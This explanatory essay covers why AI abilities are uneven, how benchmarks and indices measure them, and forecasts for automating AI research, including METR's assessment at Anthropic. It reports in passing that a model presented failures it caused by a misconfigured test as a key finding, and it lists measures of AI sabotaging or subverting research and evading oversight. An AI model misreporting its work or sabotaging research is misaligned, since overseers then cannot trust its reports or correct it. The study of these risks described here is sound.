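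OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, without anyone listing the skills it should learn. The text included recipes, contracts, chess commentary and computer code, and a model can't predict all of that without learning a little about each. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer trivia questions when its prompt included a few examples. But its abilities were shallow, and in OpenAI's tests it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about a tenth of five-digit sums right.

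Learning to predict text is a poor way to acquire depth, because the text includes people's mistakes and leaves out most of their working. A web page may give the product of two long numbers, but seldom the steps in between. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which made the model more helpful and better at following instructions. But raters can't reliably reward a better answer if they can't tell that it's better. As a result, ChatGPT in 2023 was broad but mostly unskilled.

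### Training on answers that a program can check

Depth came from a different kind of training, which OpenAI's o1 made well known in September 2024. It works like this:

1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model makes several attempts at one problem, reasoning at length each time.
3. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.
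5. The cycle repeats over a very large number of problems.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each score, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Although the method doesn't score individual reasoning steps, useful habits, such as double-checking a result, become more common over many problems because they appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

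If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is probably why breadth had to come first. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. One that succeeds once in a billion attempts will almost never have a success to learn from. AlphaZero could start from random moves because one side usually wins even a badly played game, but a program that types random characters will almost certainly never prove a theorem. Training on general text made language models good enough to be right some of the time.

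Work in mathematics and programming is easy to check. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, or verify every line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Toby Ord thinks this advantage explains why AI abilities are so uneven. He adds that there is little theory about how a system would get past human level in skills without such a check.

Models learn a skill much faster when each attempt can be checked quickly. If a skill takes 100,000 attempts to learn and each check takes ten seconds, a developer running a thousand at once would finish in about 17 minutes. If each attempt meant running a café for a year, learning the skill would take a century, even with a thousand cafés.

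Ord's argument also suggests which dangerous skills will improve first. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so hacking should improve early. Growing a virus in a laboratory takes days or weeks, and nobody can rerun a long political deception thousands of times, so these skills should improve later unless they carry over from other skills.

### The mathematical peaks of 2026

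The new training has taken models furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

AI systems have also settled questions that people had failed to answer. One system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that the startup's research system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model and had the proof by the third day.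 The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

Days later, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed an AI-made proof in Yang-Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atoms. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. Linford (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the physicists affirmed the version in Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

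Computer-checked proofs recur here because the training requires the same kind of check that lets mathematicians trust a proof they haven't read.

Ord was impressed by the Erdős result because it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody knew were related. But he thinks mathematicians who fear for their jobs focus too narrowly on proofs. There are infinitely many statements to prove, so someone has to choose the interesting ones, and the greatest mathematicians invent new concepts, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July 2026, Ord thought AI had not shown that kind of creativity. No program can judge whether a question is interesting, and the November proofs are not evidence against his view, because people had posed the Aaronson-Ambainis and Yang-Mills problems long before any AI worked on them.

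### How the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. A benchmark that every model passes can't show which model is better, and a model from 2023 may never have been tested on the benchmarks of 2026. The index addresses both problems with a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.

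*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model has a capability C, and a benchmark has a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the results it has.

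Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one old and one new. Model A scores 73% on the old one and 12% on the new one. The formula puts A's capability 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 30 points harder. Model B was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. B is therefore 20 points ahead of A.

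The formula also shows why a benchmark becomes less useful for comparing models once their capabilities far exceed its difficulty. With the same slope, models at 166 and 174 would score 40% and 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 170, but 99.0% and 99.5% on one with a difficulty of 120. A few ambiguous questions could hide the smaller gap.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two values fix the scale, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that in theory a ten-point rise should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

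Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later in November.

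Differences of two or three points deserve less attention. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as new results arrive, which raised GPT-6 Astra's from 166 at release to 169 by November. The ADeLe Team criticizes composite indices for this kind of revision, but the change is small compared with two years of progress.

A bigger limitation is that the index has only one dimension. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the rival Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both subjects have plenty of checkable tasks, so Ord's argument doesn't explain this difference. It may come from what each company chose to train on.

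A single scale works even less well when it includes humans. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. On a single axis, the difficulty of such a benchmark would have to sit below the humans' ability and above the ability of models that beat the same humans at other things. The post therefore gives every test-taker four ability scores instead of one.

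### Two models level on the index and 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho also tested AI agents on some of his regular work tasks in February 2026, and they failed every one. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends testing agents this way because all the benchmarks seemed to be running into the same bottlenecks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a larger trial from October. Six models did 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article, and people marked the results against the standards for Epoch's own staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

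The models were better at clearly defined jobs like coding and data analysis than at ones that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a graph with too much information to read easily.

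The next round came a month later, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two score about the same on the index. None of the six models in the trial met the staff standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor's work at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

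If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's models rose about five points on the index without improving at Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's rose about eight points and improved at the tasks by 17 percentage points. Epoch's set of tasks is small, and models rank differently on GDPx, a benchmark covering 11 valuable fields, from chip design to law (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, but calls Astra bad at software engineering. So the index shows fairly well which generation a model belongs to, but it is a poor guide to which of two leading models will do a given job better.

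A model can average 82% and still pass no tasks, because a finished piece of work has to be right in every respect that matters. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with the same independent probability, it meets all ten about 1% of the time when that probability is 65%, 14% when it is 82%, 60% when it is 95% and 90% when it is 99%. Usable work would therefore arrive late and rather suddenly, after a long period in which the average rose but people still had to fix everything.

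That has already happened to basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates the task. One Useful Thing describes the general pattern using the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient", meaning the one lagging part that holds back a whole system. Solving it can release many abilities at once.

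### Ten abilities, scored separately

A profile of a system's abilities shows which ones are lagging. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, bases its profile on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard account of how human mental abilities fit together. It divides each of the ten into narrower abilities with their own tests, and gives each of the ten a maximum of ten points so that no single strength can dominate the total.

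| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 already had most of the available points for general knowledge, as one would expect from a model trained mainly to predict text. The reasoning score then rose by seven points and the mathematics score by six in the period when developers began training on checkable answers, while the scores for three abilities didn't change.

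Whether the profile became more even depends on the measure. GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one, but the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. GPT-5 also reached the maximum score on two abilities, so the real spread was probably wider than the scores show.

An overall score can also be calculated so that uneven abilities lower it. One reader commenting on the article by Hong and colleagues cited a method of this kind that lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to about 24%. A harsher method would multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 zero because its memory score is zero. That seems too harsh for a model so many people found useful, but it is about right for a job that requires remembering what happened last week.

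Some of these rows would look different at the end of 2026. Retrieval, for example, includes not inventing facts, and current models invent them much less often. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

Checkable answers may not explain the weakness in memory. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve at a task with practice. The first results suggested that they struggle to. A board game has a clear result, so this counts against the view that checkable answers explain everything. The difficulty is learning after developers have finished training the model, and a result that is easy to check doesn't by itself give the model that ability.

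### Taste, judgment and knowing when to stop

Ethan Mollick, who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", had early access to Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, a definition that excludes physical work and dealing with people. He calls the model "almost" AGI by that definition.

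Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, deliberately chose very different tests. From a single request, Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, although he could find no public instructions for this. It used other programs' code to work out how to control the keys, and wrote six games that ran the first time. He also asked it for a business that would earn $20,000 a year from twenty minutes of his attention a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which park and water projects were about to get funding. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, and doubted that it could do so alone.

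These results complicate Ord's argument, since no program can mark a business plan. Either some of the skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to such work, or the companies have found other ways to train models for it. Language models have gone from a low level of skill across a broad range of tasks to a fairly high one.

The gaps showed in a project based on a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for an enjoyable version. The model researched 35 major works and Auden's scattered remarks on them, and Mollick found no major errors. The first website it built was accurate but joyless, with weekly tests, and the second had a childish bell-ringing game. The model also explained the poems' rhythms confidently without checking what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but found none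 of them on its own.

So the AI could do the work but couldn't tell that it was bad. That fits Ord's account well, because nobody has a program that can detect whether work is joyless. Mollick isn't sure whether the cause was the AI's weakness, his vague instructions or a difference in taste.

新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a longer experiment by Mollick, in which Fable 5.2 led a team of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days. Many were poor, and the agents kept choosing the same themes, so Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. When he later sent agents to see what was going on, he learned that the AI had set up a bureaucracy to manage the polishing, with a rulebook of 87,000 words. The same report mentions an Anthropic engineer who gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder. Eight days later, after using more than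 a thousand agents, it had produced a prototype operating system that started up on a laptop. Whether an operating system starts is a clear test of success, whereas polishing has no natural end.

Mollick had already used the phrase "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He applied it to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were superhuman at some tasks but so unreliable at others that people needed expertise to know which were which. In November 2026 he still used the phrase, but he thought the jaggedness was no longer about simple errors.

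### Whether abilities are becoming more even

The earlier evidence on whether models are becoming more uneven was mixed. Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index was lower for the later of two Gemini models, but in Krakauer's tentative results, a single number explained less of the variation among recent models. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task (in hours of human work) that a model completes half the time, are another kind of evidence.

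METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons for software work had grown exponentially, but models did much worse on messier, less structured tasks. METR also found that horizons can differ by a large factor. Three further experiments on somewhat more realistic tasks showed little sign of slower growth, but couldn't rule it out for the full range of software engineers' work.

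A shorter time horizon on messy tasks has very different consequences from a slower-growing one. Suppose models have a horizon of 32 hours on tidy tasks and one hour on messy ones, and both double every six months. The messy horizon is five doublings behind, so it will always lag by two and a half years. Over the next six months, the gap grows from 31 hours to 62 but the ratio stays at 32 to 1, so one could describe the profile as getting more uneven or as keeping its shape. If the messy horizon doubled only once a year, the lag would grow, and models could be doing year-long software projects while still failing at messy tasks that take a week.

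Recent results suggest that models have advanced furthest on work that is both long and easy to check. *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* reports one such result in software engineering ("SWE"). The set-up mostly splits a big task into smaller ones, which the author thinks current models need to do well.

Models are improving in their weaker areas too. Operating a computer through its screen used to be a notable weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on one test of this skill, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

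The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because its standard is a human professional's work, which stays fixed. It consists of real freelance projects, from architecture to animation, and people judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose sixfold, from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. Better software around the models may account for some of the increase. The best system still fails on more than five in six projects.

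### A rising floor or a longer list of missing skills

One interpretation of this record is that models' weakest abilities are catching up with their strongest. Earlier models invented facts and failed at arithmetic, while critics of current models complain about their taste. On this interpretation, a few more years of similar progress will remove the remaining weaknesses.

Ord, by contrast, sees a history in which AI repeatedly goes from weak to near-perfect scores on a benchmark, and people then discover that there is more to master. There may be one more layer of ability left, or many. EBR-bench and the 87,000-word rulebook look like examples of such layers, since few people worried about whether an AI could stop polishing its work until it was able to polish at all.

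New benchmarks with low scores are weak evidence for Ord's view, though. The best model on GDPx scored only 12%, but people who want to measure frontier models choose tasks that those models fail. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks are set by what past AI could do, not by what people can do. New tests with low scores would therefore keep appearing even if the floor were rising fast. Tasks chosen because they are part of someone's job, such as Epoch's and those in the Remote Labor Index, are better evidence. On these tasks, the floor is clearly rising from a very low level.

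How long the gaps last depends on whether they close at the same time or one after another. FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from about 5% to saturation in 14 months. If ten skills were missing and each took that long, closing the gaps one after another would take nearly 12 years, compared with 14 months if they all closed at once. Developers can work in parallel on the gaps they know about, but some gaps, such as the endless polishing, appear only when a model is good enough to reach them, so work on those has to start later. Ord's picture therefore depends on there being many hidden gaps, each visible only after the one before it closes. The short list of known gaps, mainly judgment and learning from experience, doesn't rule that out but gives little support to a figure like ten.

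Whether a system crosses a dangerous threshold depends more on which skills it lacks than on how many. Poor taste in web design doesn't stop a system from carrying out a cyberattack. A system that can't learn from its own mistakes would probably be bad at a campaign lasting months, which offers some protection until it improves. But a team of a thousand agents may be more dangerous if it doesn't know when to stop.

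## Automating AI research before other work

Language models learn fastest when a program can check their answers, and a program can check much of the work of building a language model. For example, it can check whether code runs and whether a new training method beats the old one on a test. AI systems could therefore become superhuman at AI research while they still can't run a café, and then help to build a successor that can. On this path, capability rises steeply in a small cluster of skills, then generality increases quickly. AlphaGo also became highly capable in one field, but its skill at Go couldn't produce any other skill.

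### The AI 2027 ladder

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told this path as a detailed story in which AI systems climb four steps:

1. A superhuman coder does any programming job at an AI company as well as the best engineer there, but faster and more cheaply.
2. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the mental work of AI research, including deciding what to try.
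3. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than the best human researcher.
4. A superintelligence is far better than the best human at every mental task.

The first three steps stay within one field, so AI gains nearly all its breadth in the last step. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

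Several of them have since revised their forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. They raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

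The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), barely changed the forecast dates but added a new method. The earlier forecasts extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need. The new method extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers. It subtracts one from the speed-up, so that no help counts as zero, and estimates how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI made engineers three times as fast, the remainder would be 2. Three doublings would raise it to 16, making engineers 17 times as fast.

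In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that an AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier mainly because a METR assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

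The November forecast combines several extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of them use data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Earlier in the year, *AIs can now often do massive easy to verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly double its author's previous estimate.

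### What removing people would cost

It is hard to tell when an AI is a "superhuman researcher" because there is no agreed way to score research. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes asking instead how much a field's output would fall if all the people in it stopped working, and how much if all the machines did. This gives three milestones, which Cotra applies first to AI research and then to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

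| Milestone | Definition | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls by less than 100% | Within a couple of years, perhaps already | After AI research supremacy, as AI and robots spread through the industry |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would cut output more than losing the people | A couple of years after adequacy | After production adequacy |
| Supremacy | Removing the people would raise output | Within a year after parity | Last of the six |

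Cotra made these estimates in April 2026, so they put AI research adequacy at about 2028, parity at about 2030 and supremacy at about 2031.

No major industry has reached even the first milestone. In farming, for example, the harvest would fall by 100% without human workers, because the tractors would stand idle, and would probably fall by more than 90% without machines. These losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each produce much less without the other. Chess has reached supremacy, since adding a person to a chess program only slows it down.

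Suppose an AI company would lose 80% of its progress without its researchers and 60% without its AIs. Its AIs are adequate but not at parity. If better models changed those losses to 50% and 85%, the company would be past parity. Cotra's definition of full automation is stricter, and requires that the company lose less than 25% of its progress without its researchers.

In terms of these milestones, the first step of the AI 2027 ladder, an automated coder, is parity for programming alone. Lifland and colleagues now define the second step, a superhuman AI researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is also parity, but with a stronger human team. A company could therefore reach the second step while its human researchers were still doing useful work.

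AIs could become adequate at AI research, working alone, without anyone noticing, because ordinary use wouldn't reveal it and nobody has a reason to test for it. Barely adequate AIs would make only a tiny fraction of the progress that people and AIs make together, so a company that handed over its research to them would lose nearly all its progress for as long as the test lasted. The test could also take a long time. Cotra guessed that agents working alone in April 2026 would get stuck within weeks, but thought it possible that tens of thousands of them, writing a lot of terrible code, would advance the field a little over several years.

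Parity matters more for the speed of progress. At that point, Cotra writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, millions of AI researchers would in effect be at work instead of thousands of people. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, so AI's abilities would spread from AI research to other work.

The production milestones are more disputed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks AI that could sustain and multiply itself without people is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about robots and about tacit knowledge, which workers have but have never written down. An AI could be far past parity in research and still depend on technicians to keep a chip factory running.

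### Amdahl's law

The usual objection to a rapid climb is that research has slow steps that AI can't hurry. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of the work in a 100-day project runs 100 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 0.9. The other ten days remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, about 9 times faster. If 99% of the work runs 100 times faster, the project takes 1.99 days, about 50 times faster.

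Past a certain point, speeding up the fast part of the work even more adds little to the overall speed. If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the whole runs 9.2 times faster. Running that 90% 1,000 times faster raises the overall speed-up only to 9.9, and even infinite speed would give 10. Running another 5% of the work 100 times faster, along with the original 90%, would raise it to about 17.

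In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and that the company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Experiments are a harder limit, since a training run needs scarce chips for days or weeks no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the same reasoning in reverse to infer bottlenecks from the rise in the amount of code at Anthropic. Suppose that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that the other work took half of everyone's time. Then faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A bigger rise would suggest that AI is speeding up the other work too, or that the proportions aren't fixed. It could also mean that much of the extra code isn't useful. One commenter on Kwa's post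 suggested that teams now test more ideas because code takes less effort to write, but find good ones about as often as before.

### Choosing better experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part is a fixed amount of work, but a researcher with better judgement, or "taste", might reach the same result with fewer experiments. Suppose the ten slow days in the 100-day project are all experiments, and a better researcher needs only a quarter as many, each taking as long as before. The slow part falls to 2.5 days and the whole project to 3.4, which makes it 29 times faster instead of 9.

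There is some evidence that models are gaining this kind of judgement. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared models' choices of the next step in research sessions with those of its staff. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But choosing which problem to spend a year on is much harder, and gentic.news still lists that as a human advantage.

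Good research taste can eliminate only unnecessary experiments, and nobody knows how many of today's experiments are unnecessary. Researchers run experiments because they can't predict the results, and some questions, such as whether a method still works in a very large model, may need a very large experiment.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Most forecasts of automated AI research extrapolate from indirect measures, such as computing power or the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes tracking the research itself, using a list of tasks modelled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. O*NET's entry for computer researchers is too vague to be useful, with tasks such as "analyze problems to develop solutions". Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle.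 The operations category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

Each task gets a rating for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists, and at 3, it does large pieces of the work under close direction. At 4, it leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

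The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, which Epoch AI calls quite subjective. Averaging them would be misleading because tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall speed-up, a principle known as Amdahl's law. If every task but one had a rating of 5, and the last took up a tenth of researchers' time and couldn't be sped up, the average would be close to 5 but research could become at most ten times faster. Epoch AI adds that AIs might do research in ways that don't resemble human work, in which case a list of human tasks would miss the change.

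Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's own AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the headline figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

Anthropic's chart also shows how the share of tasks at each level of automation has changed over time, and people have extrapolated from these trends. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The remaining tasks are probably harder than those AI already leads, since companies automate the easy ones first, and a straight extrapolation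 doesn't account for this.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and argue that no single one is reliable.

| Where the data come from | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI alone against people alone and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computing power needed for a given performance |
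| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-made work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company figures | Number and performance of researchers; how the company divides its computing power; computing as a share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Many of these measures are about oversight, because automated research could produce more work than people can check. Chan and colleagues would worry if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were rising. The comparison of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams addresses Cotra's question most directly. Company figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. For example, computing's share of spending could rise because AI had replaced researchers or because chips had become more expensive.

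### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure whether progress has sped up, without considering the tasks. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data that included scores for unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*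 (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public evidence is also mainly about tasks with clear answers.

Still, the result surprised people who study the question. Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of reaching that by November was less than 4%. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold acceleration for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

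Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms accounted for half of past progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or two and a half times as fast if they accounted for two-thirds.

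Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the pace of progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace without more chips then takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra roughly guesses that AI must multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double progress. That is a large bottleneck, but the square-root rule sets no upper limit on the pace, unlike the fixed slow step in Amdahl's law.

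Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits Cotra's guess. In a March poll of 130 staff, the median estimate had been about fourfold, according to gentic.news. These reports are weak support for the guess. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that such a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

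Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company crosses a threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Because these estimates are so uncertain, a company can pass a threshold months before anyone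 agrees that it has.

### Reasons to doubt the climb

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, stresses the work between tasks, which a list of tasks leaves out. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* illustrates a similar argument with the history of the software company Scalyr. Tracking down faults there required years of experience with that particular system. When the largest customer left, the founders spent months working out that a seemingly minor detail of their original product was its main strength, and then years building on it. An AI could do every task on a founder's list and still fail to notice that the list should change.

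Toby Ord objects that research involves more than programming. Even if AI wrote all the code, it might still lack the creativity that Ord finds missing in AI mathematics. Epoch found a similar weakness when it tried AI on Epoch's own work.

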